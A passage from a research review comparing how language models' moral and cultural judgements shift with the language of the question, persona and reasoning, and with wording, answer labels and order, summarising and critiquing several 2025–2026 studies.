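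English has a much larger lead on UniMoral, and translation cannot explain it. The models' English, Spanish and Russian verdicts differed from one another in only 9% to 13% of cases, yet the English and Russian scores were 0.18 apart. Part of this gap may arise because English and Russian speakers judged some cases differently while the models gave both groups much the same answers.

On the English benchmarks, the models' verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish in 18% of cases, from those in Russian in 20% and from those in Chinese in 21%. Their explanations were more alike. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B classify the explanations of Qwen3.5 27B, the model with the best overall score. In five languages, the most common form of reasoning was utilitarianism, which judges an action by its effect on everyone's welfare, at 38% to 56% of the total. In Hindi, reasoning from duties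 and rules was the most common, at 38%. A human expert who checked 40 of the explanations, all in English or Hindi, mostly agreed with the classifications.

The prompts may explain much of this similarity, because many of them specified an ethical theory. The Hindi prompt for one set of cases gave the model the role of an expert in utilitarian ethics and asked which action was best for overall welfare. A model given the same instruction in six languages is likely to reason similarly in all six.

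Farid and colleagues also searched the training text of OLMo 2 32B for the sources of its explanations. Only about 3% of the text in its English explanations matched the training documents word for word, with a similarly low share in the other languages, so the model was not reciting memorised passages. Most of the matching documents were in the language of the reply, including 89% of those for Chinese. But a search for identical Chinese phrases will mostly find Chinese documents, whether or not those documents influenced the verdict.

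### Which differences between countries shrink

People around the world who consult the same model in their own languages might get answers that differ less than their views do. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, using GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. They asked it to rate 13 actions, including divorce, tax cheating and political violence, on the World Values Survey's ten-point scale, where a higher number means more justifiable. The European Values Study, a similar survey of European countries, includes the same questions.

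Vicario and colleagues used the surveys' own translations and averaged the model's ten answers to each question in each language. Where a country's survey used several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of questionnaires in each one. They then measured the distance between every two countries, once with people's answers and once with the model's. They used the same straight-line distance as bin Ahmad and Takemoto, but divided the sum of the squared differences by the number of questions before taking the square root. For example, if people in country A give divorce an 8 and tax cheating a 2, while people in country B give them a 3 and a 2, the distance between the countries is √(25/2), or 3.5. If the model answers 8 and 1 in A's language and 7 and 1 in B's, the distance between its answers is √(1/2), or 0.7.

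Distances shrank mostly between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world. Within each group, they tended to stay about the same or grow slightly. The effect also depended on the subject.

| Actions | The model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Claiming benefits without entitlement, fare dodging, tax cheating, taking bribes | Near-total condemnation in almost every country |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Clustered around the typical answers of WEIRD countries |
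| Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | Mixed, with much overlap between WEIRD and other countries |
| Political violence | More permissive, with larger differences between countries |

Most of the compression came from the second row, where people's views vary widely between countries but the model's answers varied much less. The model also condemned bribery and tax cheating almost everywhere, but this did little to narrow the gap between WEIRD and other countries, because strict views on these actions are common in both groups.

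Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of the shift on personal matters. In their results section, they describe the model as stricter than people outside WEIRD countries. But people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, so a model whose answers cluster around theirs should be more permissive than people elsewhere. The compression doesn't depend on which description is right.

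Some of the compression follows from the method, because countries that share a language are assigned the same model answers however much their people disagree. English accounts for 86% of Kenya's score and 81% of Singapore's, so both countries must resemble Britain and the United States in the model's answers. Spain and Mexico must be nearly identical too. This resemblance matters in practice, since a Kenyan who consults the model in English does get the same answers as a Briton, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned similar values from texts in different languages. Researchers could test that by repeating the comparison using only pairs of countries with different languages.

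### Does language carry experience of institutions?

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) proposed a more specific reason for language effects. Where officials are corrupt, people may see an informal payment as a sensible way to get a permit. If they write sympathetically about such payments, a model could learn to judge the payments more leniently in their language. Judgements should then differ most between languages whose speakers live under very different institutions.

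Powdthavee tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 in nine languages. The countries representing these languages ranged from 89 for Danish to 23 for Bengali on an index where a higher score means less corruption. The models rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 5.

In the first study, the cases named the institutional context directly, and Powdthavee found none of the predicted effects. One possible reason was that words such as "bribe" trigger a standard response that models learn in safety training, whatever the language. The second study therefore used 15 cases in two versions, an explicit one that named the institution's failure and an ambiguous one that left it open. Nine control cases concerned private matters, such as deceiving a friend.

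For each case, Powdthavee calculated the standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings. He also checked whether pairs of languages that differed more in their institutions differed more in their ratings. To get p-values for these correlations, he shuffled the languages many times and counted how often an equally strong correlation appeared by chance.

| Prediction | Result | p-value |
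|---|---|---|
| Ratings vary more across languages in ambiguous cases than in explicit ones (main test) | In the predicted direction | 0.086 |
| Ratings vary more across languages in ambiguous cases than in controls (secondary test) | Yes | 0.007 |
| Differences in ambiguous ratings follow differences in institutions | Correlation of 0.16 | 0.206 |
| This correlation is stronger for ambiguous cases than for explicit ones | 0.16 against −0.28 | 0.036 |
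| The ambiguous correlation without Chinese (added after seeing the data) | 0.52 | 0.033 |

The main test was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The clearer difference between ambiguous and control cases could also come from the number of translations. Each ambiguous case had one translation per language, whereas each control case had two, a direct one and a more natural one. Averaging over two translations partly cancels out their quirks, but the quirks of a single translation remain and can make the languages look more different. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, was also the main translator.

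The result with a p-value of 0.036 is also fragile. The formula treats the 36 pairs of languages as independent, although they all come from the same nine languages. Powdthavee had planned to correct for testing three main hypotheses but did not, and multiplying the p-value by three gives 0.11. The result also relies on the negative correlation for explicit cases, −0.28. In the first study, which used explicit cases in the same languages, that correlation was 0.38, so the measure seems too unstable across similar studies to support much of a conclusion.

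Leaving out Chinese produced the correlation most favourable to the hypothesis. Powdthavee gives reasons why Chinese might be an exception, including political moderation of Chinese models, but he found them after seeing that Chinese didn't fit the pattern. He therefore treats the result as a hypothesis for a new study. Other languages don't fit perfectly either. For example, the models were most lenient in Hindi, although Bengali has the lower score on the corruption index.

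The differences between languages were also small. Across the ambiguous cases, the standard deviation ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 points on the five-point scale. In the first study, language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in individual ratings. The hypothesis may still be right, but these two studies give little reason to prefer it to other explanations.

### GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6

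The forum post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* reports a small test of newer models from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6). The models scored social topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society", with 20 answers per topic in each of four languages.

In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality changed less. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores. The average standard deviation across languages was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each of the two smaller models, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

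Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly everything between about 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. A researcher who dropped the refusals would conclude that the model's values hardly changed with language and miss the largest effect in the test.

The author warns that the test covered few topics and languages, that the translations were imperfect, and that one number is a crude summary of a judgement. The question also combines importance and positivity, although a person can consider religion important without considering it positive. If a translation emphasised one word more than the other, the scores could change without any change in values. Without a human baseline, the test cannot show whether the models moved towards the views of people who speak each language.

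### Four explanations

A model's answer may change between languages because the translation changed the question. For example, if a translator renders "acceptable" with a word closer to "permitted", a model might answer a question about law instead of morality. Farid and colleagues checked for this by converting sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Translations of the same case had similar numbers, so they probably described the same situation, but this check could easily miss a small change in how serious an action sounds. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used a more relevant standard, asking bilingual reviewers whether people would respond to a translation in the same way as to the English.

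*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the official Spanish and French versions of a political questionnaire with new machine translations. The shifts between languages under the two sets of translations had correlations of 0.94 or more, so the choice of translation had little effect on which models shifted most. It could still have affected the size of the shifts, because adding the same amount to every shift would leave the correlations unchanged. English is also much easier to translate into Spanish and French than into many other languages. For knowledge tests in Nordic and Baltic languages, *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) found that whether a translated test could replace a native one depended on the test's content.

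Weaker ability in a language is the best explanation for some of the Hindi and Arabic results. GPT-4 struggled in Hindi even when the prompt specified which value should take priority, and the models Farid and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on UniMoral in Hindi or Arabic. Increasing the size of Qwen3.5 improved its results most in these two languages, as this explanation predicts, but the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in them than some smaller ones. Weak ability should produce errors in various directions, so it does not easily explain why several models became less favourable to abortion and more favourable to religion in Arabic.

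Safety training may differ between languages, because developers have more examples and reviewers for some languages than for others. Sonnet's refusals in Hindi fit this explanation, as does a result from DeepSeek V3 in Powdthavee's first study. On cases about institutions, DeepSeek gave an average rating of 2.36 in Mandarin, compared with 2.84 for four Western models. In English, the gap was about half as large (2.71 and 2.94). In the second study, DeepSeek was again stricter than the Western models on institutional cases in Mandarin, but not on private ones. Powdthavee attributes this to political moderation. But Chinese websites are also censored, so DeepSeek could have learned the same caution in pre-training.

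Finally, text in each language may contain its speakers' moral views. The Arabic results for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 support this explanation, since people outside WEIRD countries are generally less accepting of homosexuality and abortion. The relatively high scores for homosexuality in Chinese and the clustering of GPT-4o-mini's answers around those of WEIRD countries fit it less well. A shift could also have a cause other than the culture of a language's speakers, since people sometimes judge a dilemma differently in a foreign language.

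These explanations predict different results in the following experiments, which researchers could run on the same set of cases.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered question | Have bilingual people put the translated case back into English, then ask the model again | The new English answer moves towards the answer in the other language |
| Weaker ability | Ask factual questions about each case in the same language | The shift disappears in cases the model understands |
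| Uneven safety training | Test an open model before and after post-training | The gap between languages appears or grows only after post-training |
| Cultural content | Train one copy of a model on native text and another on the same amount of text translated from English | Only the copy trained on native text moves towards local people's judgements |

People should write the new English versions because a translation program could undo its own mistake when translating back into English. Researchers should choose cases on which speakers of the languages are known to disagree, such as divorce or euthanasia. Where people in two countries give the same answer, cultural content would not be expected to shift the model's judgement, so a study of those cases could not detect its effect. Researchers should also control the language in which the model reasons. Li, Kang and De Bie found in *Untangling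 Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) that this can matter more than the language of the dilemma.

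## The language of the persona apart from the language of the question

"Persona language" is an ambiguous term. Strictly, it means the language in which the persona is described, whoever that persona is. A researcher can describe a Saudi respondent in English or Arabic and then ask the question in either language. The model may also reason in one language and answer in another. If an English prompt tells the model to be a native Arabic speaker, the persona language is still English.

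Most studies don't vary the persona's language separately from the question's. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) used English for all its prompts and included the respondent's country as one attribute of the persona. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared Lithuanian with English for the same respondents, but the personas, questions and answer labels all changed language together. They also changed together in the survey by Haslett and colleagues, which tested Chinese and American personas in both Chinese and English on 20 models.

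With two languages and three parts of the task, there are eight combinations.

| Persona description | Question | Reasoning | What a comparison with the all-English version measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | (starting point) |
| Arabic | English | English | Effect of the persona language |
| English | Arabic | English | Effect of the question language |
| English | English | Arabic | Effect of the reasoning language |
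| Arabic | Arabic | English | Persona and question together |
| Arabic | English | Arabic | Persona and reasoning together |
| English | Arabic | Arabic | Question and reasoning together |
| Arabic | Arabic | Arabic | All three together |

A researcher can also start from the all-Arabic version and put only the persona into English. If the persona language matters more there than in an otherwise English prompt, its effect depends on the languages of the other parts, so a single number can't describe it. The language of the answer is a fourth part, which would double the number of combinations, but it matters less when the answer is only a digit.

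### Saudi and American personas on JEV

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, separated the persona language from the question language using JEV, a model TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV takes context and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option. It writes no text, so there is no reasoning language to vary, and four combinations of persona and question language cover every case. There are also no refusals, and the average answer can be calculated directly from the probabilities.

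The questions were the 24 items of the Values Survey Module 2013, such as how important it would be to have a job that family and friends respect. Most concern preferences rather than what is right, so the results are only indirect evidence about normative judgements.

Asseri and Asseri wrote 12 Saudi personas and 12 matching American ones. Each gave a country, and most added a gender, an age group or both. A version with no persona brought the number of conditions to 25. With 24 items in two languages, that gave 1,200 prompts. They sent every prompt 30 times in each of eight set-ups, which produced 288,000 answers and cost about $5.50. The 30 repeats were nearly identical, so the evidence comes from the 12 matched pairs of personas.

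The set-ups presented the same request in different ways. One followed TypeSafe's documentation and another used a typical chatbot prompt. Five more each changed one thing about the chatbot prompt, for example by reversing the answer options or describing the respondent in the third person. The last one paired an English persona with an Arabic question and an Arabic persona with an English question.

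Asseri and Asseri judged the size of the gap between Saudi and American personas by comparing it with the gap between the two countries' published scores on social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The table shows the Saudi score minus the American score. JEV's figures come from the English version of the documented set-up.

| Dimension | Hofstede (h) | JEV (d) | h × d |
|---|---|---|---|
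| Power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) | +55 | +36.8 | 2,024 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 | 4,858 |
| Masculinity (achievement over care) | −2 | +9.6 | −19 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +15.5 | 527 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 | −330 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43.2 | 691 |

The share of Hofstede's difference that JEV reproduced is

s = (h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h₆d₆) / (h₁² + h₂² + … + h₆²)

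The products add up to 7,751 and the squares of Hofstede's differences to 8,897, so the share is 87%. A share of 100% would mean that JEV's answers moved as far as Hofstede's scores do in the same direction. The share excludes movement in other directions, which was substantial. The straight-line distance between JEV's six differences and Hofstede's was 62% of the length of Hofstede's difference, mostly because JEV reversed the gap in long-term orientation.

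The next table gives the share for each combination of languages, using the chatbot prompt.

| | English question | Arabic question |
|---|---|---|
| English persona and instructions | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Arabic persona and instructions | 97.2% | 70.2% |

On average, an Arabic question lowered the share by 29.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 26.1 to 33.1. An Arabic persona lowered it by 3.9 points, but it may have had no effect, since the interval runs from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.5. A researcher who had compared only the all-English and all-Arabic versions would have found a drop of 33 points and might well have attributed it to the persona.

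The loss was concentrated in particular items. In English, Saudi personas agreed more strongly than American ones that people should never break an organisation's rules, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. In Arabic the gap was 0.06. On whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses, the gap fell from 0.30 in English to zero in Arabic. Both statements are about what people or organisations should do, so they are closer to normative judgements than most of the questionnaire. Saudi personas rated being consulted by one's boss as less important than American ones did in English, but more important in Arabic.

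The study used a single Arabic translation, so the cause could be Arabic in general or the wording of these sentences. A second, independent translation would help to separate these possibilities. The answer labels also changed language with the question, which is another possible cause.

The gap was smaller in Arabic but no less accurate. Its distance from Hofstede's differences was about 60% in both languages, because JEV's errors shrank along with the gap. Hofstede's scores are a rough standard, since they come from unmatched samples and different periods.

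Asking in Arabic without naming a country also did not make JEV answer like a Saudi respondent. On a scale where 0 is the average American persona and 1 is the average Saudi persona, JEV's answers without a persona scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic.

These results make it more likely that the translated principles or discussion, rather than the short instruction to behave like a college student, kept the Spanish groups in the experiment by Deck and colleagues from agreeing. But JEV is one unusual model, and the test involved neither Spanish nor a discussion.

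### More detail, less nationality

Adding other facts to the persona weakened the effect of the country. The table shows the share of Hofstede's difference in the documented set-up, with the whole prompt in one language.

| Persona | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 95.7% | 81.4% |
| Country and either gender or age | 88.1% | 63.7% |
| Country, gender and age | 84.9% | 57.3% |

The gap between the languages also grew, from 14 points for the simplest personas to 28 for the most detailed. The figures for country alone are the least certain, because they come from one pair of personas in each language.

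Age had a large effect. Elderly Saudi personas scored 57.6 points lower on individualism than young Saudi personas, while the gap between Saudi and American personas in English was 73.6 points. But age shifted both nationalities in much the same way, so if the effects were additive, it would not have changed the gap between them. The country must have counted for less when the description contained other information. An agent survey that gives each persona many attributes may therefore find smaller national differences than one that gives only a country, even with the same model.

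### The language of reasoning

Li and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning, and varied the language of a moral dilemma separately from the language of the reasoning. They used 847 English dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas that they rewrote in the same style. They translated each set into the other language and asked the models whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Nine models, all from 2025, completed all four combinations of English and Chinese, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

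Ernie's results on the English dilemmas show how the calculation works. Each figure is the percentage of narrators Ernie judged to be in the wrong.

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English dilemma | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese translation | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the reasoning language moved the rate by 21.2 points for the English text and 26.5 for the Chinese text, an average of 23.9. Changing the language of the dilemma moved it by 2.5 and 2.8 points, an average of 2.7. Claude's averages were below 3 points for both changes.

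The next table gives the averages for the nine models. The last column counts every verdict that changed, in either direction, and is a new calculation from each model's published figures.

| Original language of the dilemmas | What changed | Shift in the rate of "wrong" verdicts | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Language of the dilemma | 3.5 points | 18.3% |
| English | Language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 17.8% |
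| Chinese | Language of the dilemma | 3.3 points | 16.1% |
| Chinese | Language of the reasoning | 6.9 points | 13.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the language of the dilemma. That is true of the overall rate, but individual verdicts changed at least as often when the dilemma changed language, so someone who wants advice about a single quarrel has reason to care about both. The two measures differ because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate. If nine verdicts in 100 become harsher and nine become more lenient, 18% have changed but the rate is the same. The changes due to reasoning language were less balanced, because in 68% of them a narrator judged in the wrong under English reasoning was judged in the right under Chinese reasoning.

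The factor of two is also approximate. Li and colleagues' summary figures don't match the averages of the rates they list for each model, which are 11.3 points for reasoning and 7.2 for the dilemma in the English set, and 6.2 and 2.0 in the Chinese set. Reasoning has the larger figure in every version, including when they repeated the test on the English dilemmas with Google Translate (7.8 points against 3.4). Each model answered only once per condition, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed after any small edit to the prompt.

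One verdict that flipped was about wealthy parents who refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test. The model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English and sided with them when it reasoned in Chinese, whichever language the story was in.

Li and colleagues describe three more cases, which they chose because the explanations changed a lot. In these cases, the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning changed together.

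| The narrator | Verdict in English | Verdict in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Told her parents about her brother's secret daughter | Wrong: she violated his privacy | Not wrong: she acted out of concern for the family |
| Asked her sister and brother-in-law, who were staying with her, to stop showering together | Wrong: the guests did no harm | Not wrong: homeowners may set rules |
| Deleted all the controversial threads on a discussion site | Wrong: this was censorship | Not wrong: the aim was to keep order |

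The Chinese explanations for the last two mentioned Chinese family culture and the management of social media in China. The model may have treated the events as taking place there, which would change the facts of the case as well as the standard for judging it.

Across all the dilemmas, the models' moral priorities changed less than their severity. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly concerns such as care, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts. The order of these concerns was similar in English and Chinese, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

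### A persona inside the reasoning instruction

The instruction that set the reasoning language was "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." This was itself a persona, so it changed the agent's supposed identity along with its language.

Ernie's results on the Chinese dilemmas suggest that the persona's language matters. The instruction to reason in English raised Ernie's rate of "wrong" verdicts from 31.5% to 43.6%, even though Ernie never followed it on these dilemmas, so the language of the reasoning cannot explain the shift. The language of the explanation is also an unlikely cause, because the answer format put the verdict before the explanation. The remaining candidate is the rest of the instruction, including its native English speaker persona.

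Ernie was the extreme case. Among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the reasoning condition still had the larger effect on the rate, at 5.2 points compared with 3.5.

Li and colleagues tried to remove the persona in a small test with 30 dilemmas and three models. They told the models to answer in Chinese but to apply the same ethical principles as in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50.0% with the persona prompt to 36.7% without it for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. With so few dilemmas, the falls for Qwen and Claude amount to about one verdict each. A plain instruction to reason in Chinese, with no mention of a native speaker or of ethical standards, would be a cleaner test.

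### Naming a speaker or using the language

An easy way to simulate Korean advice is to tell a model in English that it is a native Korean speaker. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this gives the same results as asking in Korean. They translated 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online forum into 12 languages. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, three versions of Gemma 4 and two of Qwen3.6.

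In one part of the study, the models chose between three courses of action. Confrontation meant raising the problem directly, disengagement meant reducing contact, and redirection meant a less direct approach, such as mediation or compromise. The table shows averages across the models and languages.

| Prompt | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
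| English question, native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Translated question, answer in English | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| Translated question, answer in the same language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Using the other language for everything except the final instruction to choose an action, which was always in English, reduced confrontation by 5.3 points. Changing only the persona's language reduced it by 1.8 points. Translating the question produced most of the reduction even when the model had to answer in English. The question's language also had a larger effect than the persona's on JEV. Translation errors probably don't explain the reduction, since translating the questions and then putting them back into English raised confrontation slightly, to 35.4%.

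The average combines two groups of models with different results. The persona led to 11.1 points more confrontation than the native language on Claude Opus 4.6, 7.4 more on GPT-5.5 and 5.4 more on GPT-4o. On the five open models, the difference ranged from −0.9 to 2.9 points.

The models also wrote open-ended advice, and Won and Hu used GPT-4o to rate it. With the persona, the advice used more friendly and positive words but was less concrete and gave less help with planning. One question concerned a boyfriend who always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to". Answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested saying that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. Answering in English with the persona of a Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility.

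Advice of this kind is only partly a normative judgement. A model may rate the boyfriend as equally at fault in both cases and still give different advice about which words will work. The size and direction of the effect therefore can't be transferred to questions about fairness or justice. The warning about method still applies, because an agent survey could also name a speaker's language instead of prompting in it, and there is no reason to treat the two as equivalent just because the question is a moral one. Won and Hu had no answers from real speakers, so they could not say which version came closer to how those speakers would answer.

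### Which language comes closer to people's answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people in *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science*. They simulated a social network in which 100 agents with personas from a world survey read posts, wrote their own and voted on a survey question over 20 rounds. For 21 countries, they compared simulations in English with simulations in the local language. Agents from different countries had no contact in these simulations.

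The error is the root mean square difference between the simulated and real shares of each answer. Suppose 50% of people in a survey choose the first answer, 20% the second and 30% the third, while the agents split 80%, 10% and 10%. The error is then √[(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2²) / 3], or 0.22.

The local language gave a smaller error than English in 13 of the 21 countries. The largest improvements, up to 0.18, were in languages such as Ukrainian, Thai, Arabic and Bengali. English did better mostly in Spanish-speaking countries, by at most 0.11. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for multilingual simulation. But if the two languages were equally likely to give the smaller error in each country, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 8 would occur about 38% of the time.

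The comparison also used only one question, whether trade with other countries raises wages, lowers them or makes no difference. The question concerns a belief about economics, not a moral view. The study included a moral question, on whether a girl should follow her family's wishes about marriage, but did not compare languages on it.

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini, which simulated 17 of the 21 countries and answered the trade question badly. In a related test with 50 agents per country, its error on this question was 0.46 for Argentina and 0.47 for Peru. Assigning a third of the votes to each answer would produce an error of at most 0.47, whatever the survey found. Even if a change of language improves such a poor simulation, the result may still be far from people's opinions. Llama 4 Maverick did better, with errors of 0.26 and 0.18, but Zhang and colleagues used it for only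 four countries in the language comparison.

Other comparisons have found no reliable advantage for the local language. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), Chinese prompts improved the simulation of political opinions on a few topics, such as capitalism, but not overall. The models included GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) provides the evidence closest to normative judgement. Models predicted how appropriate people in different societies would find various kinds of behaviour. In 16 societies, prompting in the local language instead of English reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.11 points on the rating scale. With English prompts, the models predicted smaller differences between societies than the survey had found. Local-language prompts removed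 22% to 69% of this shortfall, but every model still underestimated the differences.

A further test combined four societies with four survey languages, so that society and language varied separately. Answers differed more between societies with local-language prompts than with English ones, and these added differences matched the survey better on two models but not on the other two. More varied answers are therefore not enough to show that a local-language prompt has made agents more representative. A researcher would have to compare each model's answers with those of people from the relevant society.

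## Wording, answer format and point of view

Even in a single language, a researcher can put the same case to a model in many ways. Labelling two options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" gives no reason to prefer either, so a judgement that changes with the labels is unreliable. Other changes alter what the researcher is asking. For example, a person can consistently say that their share of an inheritance is acceptable and that they want to swap it for a better one. Most tests of framing have used models without personas, but the same effects could occur in any agent survey.

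### Labels and order

In one Moral Machine dilemma, the car must kill either three elderly people crossing on a red light or its three younger passengers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, labelled the two outcomes of such dilemmas "Case 1" and "Case 2" in one prompt and "(A)" and "(B)" in another. They also swapped the labels, swapped the descriptions and made other small edits, for 16 versions in all. The table shows how often a model's choice differed from its choice in the original version.

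| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| "Case 2" printed before "Case 1" | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Descriptions in the opposite order | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Same choice in all 16 versions | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. The last row also sets a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 10% chance of changing its answer in each of the 15 reworded versions would be consistent across all of them in only 21% of dilemmas (0.9¹⁵). But noise doesn't easily explain Mistral's pattern. Its choices hardly changed when the labels were swapped and mostly reversed when the descriptions were swapped, which suggests that it chose by position on the page.

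Preferences for one answer label had distorted earlier results. Oh and Demberg found that the program behind *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* had not balanced which outcomes appeared under each label. In dilemmas between people and pets, "Case 1" saved the pets about 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have had an AMCE for species of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, an apparent preference for pets caused only by the label. In dilemmas between pedestrians and passengers, each case number always saved the same group. If bin Ahmad and Takemoto's later comparison of 52 models used similarly unbalanced dilemmas, a new preference for one label could partly explain why Gemini 1.5 Flash's judgements about pedestrians seemed to reverse between versions.

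Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements are untenable, but their results undermine some of those claims more than others. For each feature, such as gender or age, they selected about 1,000 balanced dilemmas in which the two groups differed only in that feature. They counted a choice as stable if three versions of the prompt produced the same one. Random choices would fail this test 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's preferences ranged from close to random to fairly firm. It failed the test in 70% of the dilemmas about gender, 59% of those about age, 22% of those about the number of people and 16% of those about people and pets.

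Order still matters in newer models. Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two moral violations in each pair. In 26 of 30 comparisons, this changed the ranking of moral principles or whether the choices fit a ranking at all. In one set of scenes, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the reversal and as the second least serious after it. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result in three of its six comparisons. Individual choices were probably more stable than these counts suggest, because a ranking of seven principles can change when the preference in a single pair crosses 50%.

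### Yes and no

A respondent with a settled view of an action should say yes to either "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?" and no to the other, even if the two questions are asked in separate conversations. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas to see how far they depart from this pattern, and why.

Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses the action when endorsing it means saying yes, and p₋ the probability when endorsing it means saying no. The bias is

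b = p₊ − p₋

When the prompt listed "yes" before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a bias of −0.91, which means it answered "no" to nearly every question. A model would get this score if, for example, it endorsed actions 4% of the time when endorsing them required a "yes" and 95% of the time when it required a "no".

When "no" is listed first, the published figures imply a bias of −0.49. Comparing the two orders separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. The word effect is the average of the two biases, −0.70. The position effect is half the difference between them, −0.21, and favours whichever option came last. The exact figures are uncertain because fewer of this model's answers were usable than planned.

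Balancing the order and the wording does not remove every bias. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off looked nearly neutral in the yes-or-no test, with a bias of −0.08. When neutral labels such as "A" and "B" replaced yes and no, it tended strongly to accept whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving of the action or opposing it, scoring 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. The score fell to 0.32 and then 0.22 at higher reasoning settings.

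How much a bias matters depends on how close the model is to indecision. The study describes the probability of endorsing an action with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

Here θ is the model's stance, from −1 to 1, which the study measured separately with ratings. The strength of the framing, m, is added to θ in one version of the question and subtracted in the other. The parameter s is small if the model's answers switch abruptly from one side to the other. With invented values of 0.3 for m and 0.2 for s, a model with a stance of 0.1 endorses the action 88% of the time in one framing and 27% in the other. With a stance of 0.9, the figures are 99.8% and 95%. A survey of clear-cut items could therefore make a model that is susceptible to framing look robust.

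People seem less prone to this problem. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models had a yes–no bias that the people did not.

One remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record it. In the test on 20 dilemmas, recording models from two developers agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never recorded opposite decisions. The decisions also correlated with the models' ratings, typically at 0.87.

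### Pronouns and gender

*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) tested how models judge sentences when the grammar changes but the claim stays almost the same. One pair is "You deserve a big raise because you bring in lots of clients" and the same sentence about "she". Fernandes and colleagues took 550 sentences about what someone deserves or may reasonably expect, half of them labelled fair and half unfair in the original dataset. They wrote 26 variants of each, which made 14,850 sentences including the originals. They then asked nine models, including Grok 4 Fast, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama, to classify every sentence as fair or unfair.

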